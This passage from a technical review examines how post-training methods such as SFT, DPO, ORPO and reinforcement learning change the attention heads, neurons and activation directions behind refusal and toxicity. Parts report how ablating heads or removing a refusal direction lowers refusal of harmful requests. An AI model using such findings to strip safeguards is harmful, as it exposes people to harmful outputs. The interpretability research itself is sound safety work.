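| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74–100% | 0–1.3% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 81–100% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 75–100% | 0.7–21% |

*Lowest and highest rates across the four attacks, from Huang and colleagues.*

A general increase in refusals doesn't explain this result. On a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, Llama-2's refusal rate rose from 79 to 81 per cent, and the other three models refused slightly less often than before. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming mostly changed by less than two points. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether the small losses came from the disabled heads or from the limited set of harmless examples.

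The same uncertainty applies to the gains, because the main results compare each retrained model with the original, which had not seen the additional examples. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training on refusals rather than from randomly disabling heads. Training a model on the same examples with every head left on would show how much the random disabling added.

The study also starts with tuned models, so it doesn't show how the original safety training came to rely on particular heads. A fairly small amount of further training reduced this reliance, which suggests that the architecture doesn't fix it. This complicates any audit that looks for a single component that controls refusal. If many heads can each support a refusal, disabling one would have little effect, yet such a model might well be safer than one that relies on a few heads.

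## How the training method and stage affect where changes appear

A fairly small amount of extra training made refusal in Huang and colleagues' models depend less on a few attention heads, so how developers teach a behaviour can affect where it ends up in the network. Most tuned models go through several kinds of training in a row, so comparing the base model with the final one measures their combined effect and can't show which kind caused a difference.

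In this invented example, a researcher has measured two heads' effects on refusal at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Supervised tuning caused all of the strengthening in head A. Preference optimisation made head B important, and reinforcement learning then reversed this. A comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would show the change in head A but not which stage caused it, and would miss the changes in head B.

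### Intermediate checkpoints and matched runs

Developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints, but the Allen Institute does. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used them to trace an unwanted behaviour to the DPO stage. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model complied with almost no harmful requests when they appeared alone, but with 25 per cent of them when the prompt also contained distractors. This behaviour emerged gradually across checkpoints from within the DPO stage. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, DPO raised compliance with harmful role-play from 39.3 to 70.0 per cent. Repeating the patching at each checkpoint could also link such behaviour to a component of the model.

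Measured changes also depend on the starting checkpoint. *ReMiT* (2026) found that the gap between the probabilities that a base model and a model trained by reinforcement learning gave to the same text narrowed substantially after midtraining. A researcher who starts from the checkpoint before midtraining could therefore attribute midtraining's changes to reinforcement learning. The text came from the midtraining data, so the gap may have narrowed less on other text.

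Researchers also need to run the same test on every checkpoint. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that post-training adjusts a mechanism, learned in pretraining, that makes models follow cues such as a suggested answer. In the base models, some of the heads that read the cue were already among those that attended to it most. But the study didn't patch single heads in the base models, so it doesn't show how much their effects grew, or at which stage.

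Even with a full set of checkpoints, researchers can't easily tell why two stages changed a model differently, because the stages usually differ in training objective, data and length, and each starts from the model the previous stage produced. To separate these factors, a researcher can train several copies of the same checkpoint and change one factor at a time. Each version needs more than one run, because random details such as the order of the examples also affect the result. If a head's effect is 0.30 after one method and 0.20 after another, but repeated runs of the first method range from 0.18 to 0.33, the difference between the methods may be random variation.

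### Three ways to teach refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods of training models to refuse harmful requests. They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, which gave nine tuned models.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example replies.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT) does the same, but the replies include reasoning, written by GPT-4o, about whether the request is safe.
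- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses pairs of chosen and rejected replies, as DPO does.

ORPO adds a second term to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen reply $y_c$, to make that reply more likely than the rejected reply $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c) - \beta \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

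$p(y)$ is the model's probability for the reply, averaged per token, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The second term is $0.69\beta$ when the two replies have equal odds and $0.22\beta$ when the chosen reply has four times the odds of the rejected one. Nguyen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't need a fixed copy of the starting model for comparison.

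The three methods reduced harmful answers by quite different amounts. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 65.5 per cent of one set of harmful requests, many of them disguised. This fell to 34.3 per cent after SFT, 6.7 per cent after Ra-SFT and 1.2 per cent after ORPO. All three methods also made Llama refuse more harmless requests that sound harmful. The base model refused 6 per cent of these, and the tuned models refused between 34 and 60 per cent.

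To find the components responsible for the refusals, Nguyen and colleagues patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They patched whole layers first and kept the five with the largest effects. Within those layers, they tested the feed-forward blocks and the five attention heads that attribution patching had ranked highest. They measured effects using the logit difference between a refusal token and a compliance token.

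| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | head 25, layer 30 (0.75) | feed-forward, layer 31 (0.81) | feed-forward, layer 29 (0.63) |
| Gemma-2-9B | feed-forward, layer 40 (0.45) | feed-forward, layer 39 (0.93) | feed-forward, layer 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B | feed-forward, layer 32 (0.79) | feed-forward, layer 31 (0.90) | feed-forward, layer 32 (0.87) |

*The component with the largest effect in each tuned model. The number in brackets is the average correlation between the original ranking of components and rankings from resampled prompts, where 1 means the same order every time.*

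Nguyen and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks dominate refusal in Qwen under all three methods, while Llama shifts from attention heads under SFT to feed-forward blocks under Ra-SFT and ORPO. The word "shift" could mislead, because it describes a difference between three models trained separately from the same start. Also, an attention head ranks first in only one of the nine models.

That head works against refusal. Its effect was −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after Ra-SFT and −0.15 after ORPO, where a negative value means that removing the component's signal makes refusal more likely. The Llama result is therefore poor evidence that SFT places refusal in attention heads. The head's effect is negative in all three models, so it may have been there since pretraining. Component effects for the base models would settle this, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report them.

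As in Frank's experiments, feed-forward blocks have an advantage because each is far larger than a single attention head. Patching all the heads in a layer together would be a fairer comparison.

In Gemma, SFT and ORPO gave every tested component an effect between 0.24 and 0.47, and Nguyen and colleagues describe these components as redundant. That description is strange because redundant components should each have little effect on their own, and ten effects of at least 0.24 add up to more than twice the whole gap. The components may instead depend on one another, or untested components may have opposing effects.

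The tests also cover only the layers with the largest effects, most of them late. Nguyen and colleagues left out the early layers because they attribute effects there to ideas of harm learned in pretraining. That may be right, but Sun and colleagues found in weight-patching experiments that early neurons held much of what tuning had changed. A search limited to late layers would miss such changes.

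### How well matched were the runs?

The training data differed between objectives, although Nguyen and colleagues say they held the base model, data and training settings fixed and varied only the objective. They trained the SFT and Ra-SFT models on 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety-related ones. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so they used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, apparently all safety-related. At the reported batch size and three passes through the data, this works out to about 262 updates for ORPO and 469 for each of the others. ORPO's greater safety could come from its objective, from training almost entirely on safety data, or from both.

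Comparing SFT with Ra-SFT is cleaner because both use the same prompts. Both also train the model to predict the next token of an example reply, so they differ only in the text of the replies. In the paper's most consistent result, found in all three models, the average difference between internal states on harmful and harmless prompts was more similar between SFT and ORPO than between either of them and Ra-SFT. The paper presents this as an effect of training method and "not just data", but SFT and Ra-SFT differ only in their data.

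The length of the reasoning could also produce some of this result. After Ra-SFT, Gemma and Qwen began their replies to both harmful and harmless prompts with a block of reasoning. At the end of the prompt, a Ra-SFT model is about to write its reasoning, whereas an SFT model is about to refuse or comply. Their internal states could differ there because the decision comes later in the Ra-SFT model, even if the decision process is much the same in both.

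Qwen's starting point is also uncertain. According to the paper, all the models began as base models, but an appendix describes Qwen3-8B as "a reasoning model" whose thinking mode was switched on for Ra-SFT and off for the other methods. Before this training, Qwen gave harmful answers about half as often as the other two models and refused more harmless requests. If it had already had alignment training, that may explain why its three results are similar.

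Nguyen and colleagues appear to have trained each of the nine models with only one random seed. Resampling the prompts shows how much the ranking of components depends on the prompts, but retraining with another seed might also change the ranking. They also report that 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance when they ran the same Gemma model twice. The study gives good reason to expect that the training recipe affects which components matter for refusal, but it doesn't yet show which part of the recipe is responsible.

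### Head activity during supervised tuning

The remaining studies cover post-training in general. They follow models as they learn tasks, mathematics or image questions, and none trains a model to refuse requests or behave acceptably. Their methods would work for alignment training, but their results only show how supervised tuning and reinforcement learning can change a network, not whether learning to refuse changes the same heads or layers.

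An early study, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), measured the activation levels of attention heads before, during and after supervised fine-tuning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. It calculated a head's activation level by multiplying its attention weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, so a head scores highly if it attends strongly to something and the loss is sensitive to that attention.

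After tuning, activity was spread more evenly across attention heads. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads are equally active and approaches 1 if a single head has all the activity, fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma-7B. In OPT-6.7B, an older model, it fell only from 0.42 to 0.38. The activity patterns for different tasks also became less alike. Checkpoints saved during tuning showed large changes after only a small number of examples.

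Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning selectively activates the heads a task needs. This is uncertain because the gradients depend on the whole network and on how well it already does the task, so a head's activation level can rise even if its own weights and attention pattern stay the same. The timing of the changes is more useful, since it suggests that checkpoints from the end of each stage may be too far apart to show the main change.

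### Heads that emerge in reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems using two methods and mapped its circuits every 100 steps. One method was supervised tuning on worked solutions. The other was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They call an attention head "emergent" if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's.

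Under supervised tuning, emergent heads accumulated. About half appeared in the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. They were mainly in the middle and late layers, except in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where they were in the early and middle layers. Under GRPO, the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward, and few remained at the end. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training tries out heads and drops those that don't help.

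These look like the recruited heads that alignment studies have struggled to find, but some could be artifacts of the method. Like head Q in the earlier invented example, some may have been just below the cut-off before training. Given the instability that Méloux and colleagues found, some heads would probably also appear and disappear between measurements even without training. Resampling the prompts at a single checkpoint would show how many.

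Another problem is that Park and colleagues swapped the clean and corrupted prompts between the base and trained models. For the base model, the clean prompt was text in the base model's style and the corrupted prompt was text in the reasoning model's style. For the trained models, they did the reverse. A head could therefore enter the circuit because of the swap rather than because of training, and this may explain some of the heads that appeared in the first 100 steps.

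Park and colleagues also disabled small groups of heads in two models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

| Model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | only in the base circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
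| 7B | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | only in the base circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.*

In the smaller model, disabling the emergent heads lowered all four scores, but disabling heads from the base circuit lowered two of them more. In the larger model, disabling the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a difference of one problem. These results don't support a general claim that reasoning depends on the emergent heads.

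Scaling the heads' outputs gave equally mixed results. Park and colleagues scaled the outputs of heads in the base model that had emerged early in one GRPO run. Amplifying them by 30 per cent raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 56 to 60, but halving them instead raised it to 63.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) shows that such lists can be unreliable. It examined two checkpoints from reinforcement learning, one dense and one 75 per cent sparse, on nine tasks. For each task, the researchers used a routing score to choose ten heads, then checked how many were among the 100 heads with the largest effects when patched. In the two checkpoints, 32 and 39 of the 90 chosen heads were among them. Random choice would give about nine, so the score did better than chance, but most of the heads it chose were outside the top 100.

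The researchers also ranked all the heads by measured effect and compared the top ten from each of the two checkpoints. The average overlap was 0.00585, equivalent to one shared head across all nine tasks, which is about what chance would produce. With single-head effects this unstable, a different list of important heads at a later checkpoint is weak evidence that training reorganised anything.

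### Ghost heads

The measure of success can also affect whether a head is detected. *Ghost Heads Across Training* follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through pretraining, midtraining and RL-Zero, the variant trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. It compares greedy patching, which considers only the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, with distributional patching, which measures the change in the probabilities of all possible answers.

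The two can disagree completely, as an invented case with two possible answers shows.

| Head patched | Probability of the right answer | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.49 → 0.51 | wrong → right |
| H | 0.10 → 0.40 | wrong → wrong |

Greedy patching gives head G full credit, although the head moved the probability by only 0.02. It gives head H no credit, although the model now samples the right answer four times as often. A ghost head, like head G, has a large greedy effect and almost no distributional effect.

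In Olmo 3, the two measures agreed on most components. The number of ghost heads peaked when the training objective changed and fell within each phase. By the end of midtraining, the patching effects had concentrated on a few heads that mattered under both measures. The peaks may occur because a new objective temporarily leaves many answers nearly tied, so a small change can decide them. A researcher who used only greedy patching just after a stage change might report new heads that hardly affect the model's answers.

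RL-Zero didn't bring the ghost heads back, even though it also changes the objective. It improved the share of problems the model solved on the first try (pass@1) without affecting the share it solved at least once in 32 tries (pass@32). Pass@1 can rise a lot while pass@32 barely changes. For example, a model with a 15 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try already has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries, so raising the chance per try to 60 per cent hardly affects pass@32. According to the abstract, two further tests confirmed that RL-Zero spread its changes across the whole model and didn't reorganise individual circuits. The ghost heads also appeared in three model families, according to the same abstract.

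This fits poorly with the idea in *Thinking Sparks!* that reinforcement learning makes a few targeted changes to attention heads. Both could be right, since the models, data and measures differ. But if reinforcement learning spreads small changes across a model, a search for the heads responsible will still return a list, because some heads always rank highest.

A change that is easy to see inside the network may also have little effect on the answer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied models trained with GRPO to choose moves in a board game. Training reorganised how the middle layers represented whose turn it was, but changing those representations wasn't enough to change the move. Information about the board became decisive only in the late layers.

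### Which way a reward pushes attention

In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) measured the direction in which training was about to push a network, whereas the studies above examined networks after training had changed them. In Qwen3.5-4B, which can answer questions about images, they identified a few attention heads that find the relevant part of a picture. Disabling four of these heads reduced accuracy by 13.2 percentage points more than disabling four random heads in the same layers. The "alignment" in the paper's subtitle refers to pointing these heads at the right region of an image, not to alignment training.

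For each head, they defined a routing score $s$, the logarithm of its attention to the relevant region divided by its attention to an equally large area of background. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction $-g$, where $g$ is the gradient of its loss. For a small step of size $\eta$, the routing score changes by about

$$\Delta s \approx \eta\, \|g\|\, \|\nabla s\| \cos\theta$$

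where $\nabla s$ is the direction that raises the score fastest and $\theta$ is the angle between it and $-g$. If the two are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the step leaves the routing score unchanged.

Wang and colleagues compared the gradient from the outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, with the gradient from an extra loss that directly rewards looking at the right region.

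| | Outcome reward | Extra attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of gradient | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Cosine with the routing direction | −0.04 to 0.04 | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Groups of answers in which it raised the routing score | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The outcome gradient was about 18 times as large but nearly orthogonal to the routing direction, as two random directions among millions of weights almost always are. It could still have a larger effect, since a gradient of 1.06 with a cosine of 0.04 moves the score more than one of 0.06 with a cosine of 0.32. More importantly, the outcome reward pushed the heads towards the relevant region in some groups and away from it in others, so its effects tended to cancel out. The count of two in eight understates the outcome reward's performance a little, because some of the groups contained only correct answers. GRPO compares answers within a group, so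 those groups provided no training signal.

These measurements come from a few groups of answers at the start of reinforcement learning, but results from later checkpoints are consistent with them. After 50 steps with the outcome reward alone, the heads' preference for the relevant region went from 0.760 to 0.761, where 0.5 means no preference. With the extra loss, it rose to 0.860. Overall accuracy was 75.7 per cent without the extra loss and 76.6 per cent with it, a small difference based on one training run of each kind.

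Reinforcement learning from human feedback also scores whole replies, so it doesn't specify where a head should attend either. It may also leave attention mostly unchanged, but the image results don't establish this. If a model must attend to the harmful words in a request to get a high score for refusing, the reward might push the same heads in the same direction in almost every group. Supervised tuning and DPO use different losses, so their effects could differ too. Repeating Wang and colleagues' measurement on heads involved in refusal, at the start of each stage, would test this directly. Olmo 3's public checkpoints and training data make that feasible.

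## Changes in feed-forward layers, activation directions and expert selection

Most of the studies so far searched for attention heads, which are convenient because researchers can plot where a head attends and replace its output. But training may have changed other parts of the network. Feed-forward blocks made a large direct contribution to refusal in Frank's analysis of Qwen3-8B, and they ranked first in eight of the nine models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, including all three trained with ORPO. Training may also spread a change across so many components that none accounts for much of it.

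### Directions in activation space

A direction in activation space is a vector with as many numbers as the residual stream. Researchers use it to measure one property of a model's internal state. They usually compute it by averaging the states on each of two kinds of prompt, such as true and false statements, and subtracting one average from the other. They then scale the result to length 1 and take its dot product with a state to measure how far the state lies along the direction. They can also add the direction to the state, which is called steering, to test whether it affects the output.

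The residual stream is a sum, so its position along a direction $d$ is a sum too:

$$d \cdot h = \sum_i d \cdot c_i$$

Here $h$ is the state and $c_i$ is the vector component $i$ added to it, counting the token's initial vector as one of the components. Every attention head and feed-forward neuron can therefore move the state along the same direction.

Suppose a model refuses a request when its state reaches 6 along some direction. The base model's state reaches 4 and the tuned model's reaches 7. One attention head supplies 0.4 of the increase, and 10,000 feed-forward neurons supply 0.00026 each, or 2.6 together. Ranking components by the size of their change would put the head first, since its change is about 1,500 times that of any neuron. But undoing the head's change only lowers the state to 6.6, so the model still refuses, while undoing the neurons' changes lowers it to 4.4, and the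 model stops refusing.

### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned models in four respects, mostly by examining hidden states and activation directions rather than attention heads. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each, they used the base model, the developer's final instruction-tuned version, and a version with supervised tuning only.

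To study knowledge, researchers patched the residual stream one token and one layer at a time, replacing activations from a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", with those from a true one, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They measured how far each patch moved the model's output from "FALSE" to "TRUE" to map which tokens and layers mattered. The maps of base and tuned models had correlations of about 0.97 or higher, except on one dataset where a tuned Mistral model couldn't do the task. The result also held for facts taken from the tuning data.

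Du and colleagues conclude that post-training hardly changes where a model stores knowledge. Their test is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because any two models that can do the task should give similar results in the first and last layers. In the first layers, replacing the state at "Seattle" with the state at "Paris" is almost the same as changing the word. In the last layers, replacing the state at the final token is close to replacing the answer. The maps also show where information is available during processing, and the weights that store it may be elsewhere.

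Patching states from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Tuned models therefore seem able to use the old representations of a fact but also to have developed new ones that the base model can't use. So a patch from a tuned model into its base may fail even if the component it came from matters.

The direction for truthfulness, calculated from true and false statements, was very similar in all versions of Llama. A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements from the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 81 to 99 per cent accuracy. This was within four percentage points of the tuned model's own probe on every dataset, and sometimes better. Steering the tuned model worked about equally well with either direction. Du and colleagues measured how much steering changed the gap between the probabilities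 of "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible change. The tuned model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88, and the base model's scored 0.66 to 0.90. The tests used short, unambiguous statements and forced the model to give a verdict, so the result doesn't show that tuning leaves a model's honesty unchanged.

### Why the refusal direction transferred poorly

To find a direction for refusal, Du and colleagues subtracted the model's average state on 128 harmless requests from its average state on 128 harmful ones. They then added this direction to the model's states on other harmless requests and counted how many it refused.

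| Tuned model | Nothing added | Its own direction | Its base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised tuning only | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 75 | 9 |

*Percentage of harmless requests refused, from Du and colleagues.*

In most of these models, the base model's direction induced far fewer refusals than the tuned model's own. The most likely reason is that the two directions reflect different things. The Llama base model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests, so the difference between its two averages mostly reflects the content of the requests. The tuned model refused 98 per cent, so its difference also reflects its upcoming refusal. But the base direction can't reflect content alone, because adding it to the base model raised that model's refusals of harmless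 requests from 1 to 59 per cent.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers obtained the directions. For each model, they chose the layer and token position that worked best. For Llama, they used the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the two models had different templates. A difference in position could make two directions look unrelated. But transfer was also weak in Qwen and Gemma, where the positions matched.

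The vector's length may also affect the result. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, and a base model that separates harmful from harmless requests less sharply will have a shorter direction. In a second test, they removed a direction from the states, which makes its length irrelevant. In Qwen, removing the base direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 per cent, nearly as much as removing the tuned model's own direction, which reduced them to 4 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma, the base direction still had little effect. They count the Qwen result as another failure of transfer, which seems too strong.

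The Llama model with supervised tuning only is a clear exception, at 85 per cent. Du and colleagues suggest that it is more likely to refuse, and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They can't test this with their data, because the two models aren't consecutive stages of one training run. The Allen Institute made the supervised version, and Meta made the Instruct model from the same base with its own data.

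Transfer from a tuned model to its base model seems to work better than the reverse. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which a tuned model's refusal direction also worked in its base model. This suggests that the base model's later layers can already turn the signal into a refusal, and that tuning may mainly teach the model to produce the signal. Davidson and colleagues' results with instruction vectors suggest the same about instruction following in three base models.

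The last comparison concerned confidence, the probability that a model gives to the token it chooses. Entropy neurons are feed-forward neurons in the last layer that write large vectors without favouring particular tokens. They act through the rescaling before the output, which raises or lowers the differences between all the logits together. Du and colleagues identified ten such neurons in each model. Between 8 and 10 were the same in a base model and its tuned version, with very similar weights, so they conclude that these neurons can't explain why tuning changes confidence. But they compared only the neurons' weights, and if tuning changed an entropy neuron's input, the neuron could be much more active with the same weights, as with the attention heads that passed on a signal from earlier neurons in the weight-patching experiments.

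### Lee and colleagues on toxicity in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of what preference training does to individual neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, produce less toxic text. They trained it on 24,576 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The model had no instruction tuning, so the study concerns abusive language in the text it generates, not refusal.

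The analysis depends on writing a feed-forward block as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the state $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in all.

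Lee and colleagues trained a probe on more than half a million online comments to obtain a direction for toxicity. They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to that direction. Many of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

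After DPO, the toxic neurons were less active, although their weights were almost exactly the same. The weights in every part of the model, including the attention heads, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before DPO. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had shifted the residual stream by a fairly consistent amount, away from the states that activate the toxic neurons. They call this shift an offset and say that the model learned to bypass these neurons without losing them.

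They traced the offset to tiny changes in many earlier feed-forward neurons. The value vectors of these neurons mostly moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but the changes still add up to the offset because GPT-2's nonlinear function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training changes its value vector by −0.02 along the offset, the neuron contributes (−0.1) × (−0.02) = 0.002 along the offset, and a thousand such neurons contribute 2.

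Lee and colleagues made a few of the toxic neurons much easier to activate in the model trained with DPO, and toxicity returned to its original level. The neurons can therefore still produce toxic text. But this doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active, because strongly activating them might restore toxic text however DPO had suppressed it.

### Small changes across many neurons

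Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set only the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. They then repeated this with every neuron that moved the state away from toxicity after DPO, a little over half of all feed-forward neurons.

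| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 117% |

*Share of DPO's reduction in toxicity that patching reproduced, calculated from the scores that Yang and colleagues report.*

The toxic neurons account for little of the effect, especially in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues also found that DPO barely changed the weights and left toxic neurons in place. They dispute only the earlier claim that the drop in those neurons' activity explains most of the improvement.

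The paper divides the larger set of neurons into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. These are the only four combinations, so every neuron that reduced the toxicity measure belongs to one of them. The groups are useful for describing the change, but the experiment didn't discover four separate mechanisms. The figures can exceed 100 per cent because the test left out the other half of the neurons, which moved the state towards toxicity after DPO.

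A better demonstration comes from an intervention that doesn't use the DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took 55 per cent of the neurons in each model before DPO and changed their activations by 1 per cent, each in whichever direction reduced the toxicity measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score as after DPO. The model also became worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences, with its score falling from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

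Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up in the same direction. If 10,000 neurons each move the state by 0.001 in one direction, the total is 10, whereas it would typically be about 0.1 if each neuron moved the state forwards or backwards at random. Because no single neuron contributes much to the total of 10, a search for one responsible head or neuron would miss nearly all of the change.

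These results do not prove that training changed behaviour through the feed-forward weights alone. The patched activations came from the model after DPO, so they also reflect any changes in the attention heads that feed those neurons. Patching only the feed-forward weights would separate their effect from that of the attention changes. A single toxicity direction may also be unreliable. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another.

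*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that gradients are much sparser in DPO than in supervised tuning. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of gradient entries were near zero for DPO, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for supervised tuning. The chosen and rejected replies in a pair often share many tokens, and the gradients from those tokens cancel out. This suggests that DPO's changes are less diffuse, but they could still be spread over many neurons. A tenth of a 9-billion-parameter model is 900 million parameters, and the paper measures gradients at the start of training, not the total change after thousands of examples.

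The offset in GPT-2 also raises the question of whether DPO simply adds one fixed vector to the residual stream. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes this account, which it takes from earlier research, as

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d^{*}$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the original state on prompt $x$, and the direction $d^{*}$ is roughly the same for every prompt. The same paper sets out its limits. The derivation concerns a choice between two particular next tokens, so for whole replies it holds exactly only where the chosen and rejected replies first differ. Other pairs of tokens may need other directions. A fixed vector also can't produce behaviour that depends on context, such as refusing a harmful request and answering a similar harmless one. It may describe a general shift away from swearing quite well and a safety policy rather badly.

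### Comparing features in base and chat models

A single activation direction captures one property that the researcher chose beforehand. To look for changes they didn't think to test for, researchers use model diffing, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) defines as finding how two models differ by comparing their internal representations. The main tool is the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoders that Kamath and colleagues used. It breaks both models' internal states into a shared list of features and gives each feature one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. A feature whose direction has length zero in the base model counts as chat-only.

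Training a crosscoder can produce features that falsely appear to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this can happen because the training rewards explanations that use few features at a time. For example, if both models represent a polite refusal, the crosscoder might describe it with a single "polite refusal" feature in the chat model and with a combination of "politeness" and "refusal" features in the base model. The concept would then look new in the chat model although both models have it. Counting chat-only features could therefore greatly overstate how much tuning added.

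Newer crosscoders are designed to isolate real differences between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reserves one group of features for each model and another for what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves room for unshared features, and tests the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a narrow behaviour. It recovered relevant features in all ten, while the best earlier method in the comparison succeeded in six. Alignment training changes many behaviours at once, so success on these models doesn't guarantee success on a chat model.

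The training objective may affect features as well. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six preference methods in three model architectures. DPO and ORPO often made preferred and rejected text harder for a linear probe to separate, while GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in reasoning training, tended to make them easier to separate. The effects varied by architecture. DPO might have lowered the probe score without removing the information, by moving it into a form that a linear probe detects less well.

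Crosscoders give only indirect evidence about attention. They usually work on the residual stream, so a new feature could come from heads or from feed-forward blocks. But heads compute their queries and keys from that stream, so if a chat-only feature appears at the end of the user's message, a researcher can use the decomposition of matching scores described earlier to check whether it makes a later head attend there. Suppressing the feature, as Kamath and colleagues did, would then test whether the head's attention depends on it. Combining crosscoders with the decomposition would connect a feature added by tuning to a change in an attention pattern, which neither method can do alone.

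### Measuring expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, tuning can change a feed-forward layer by changing which experts the model uses, even if the experts themselves stay the same. The router multiplies each token's state by the router's weights to get one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities.

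The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to measure the overlap between their selected experts, using the same Jaccard index as for circuits. Another way is to compare the full probabilities, for instance with the KL divergence. The two measures can give different results, as this invented example with four experts and $k = 2$ shows.

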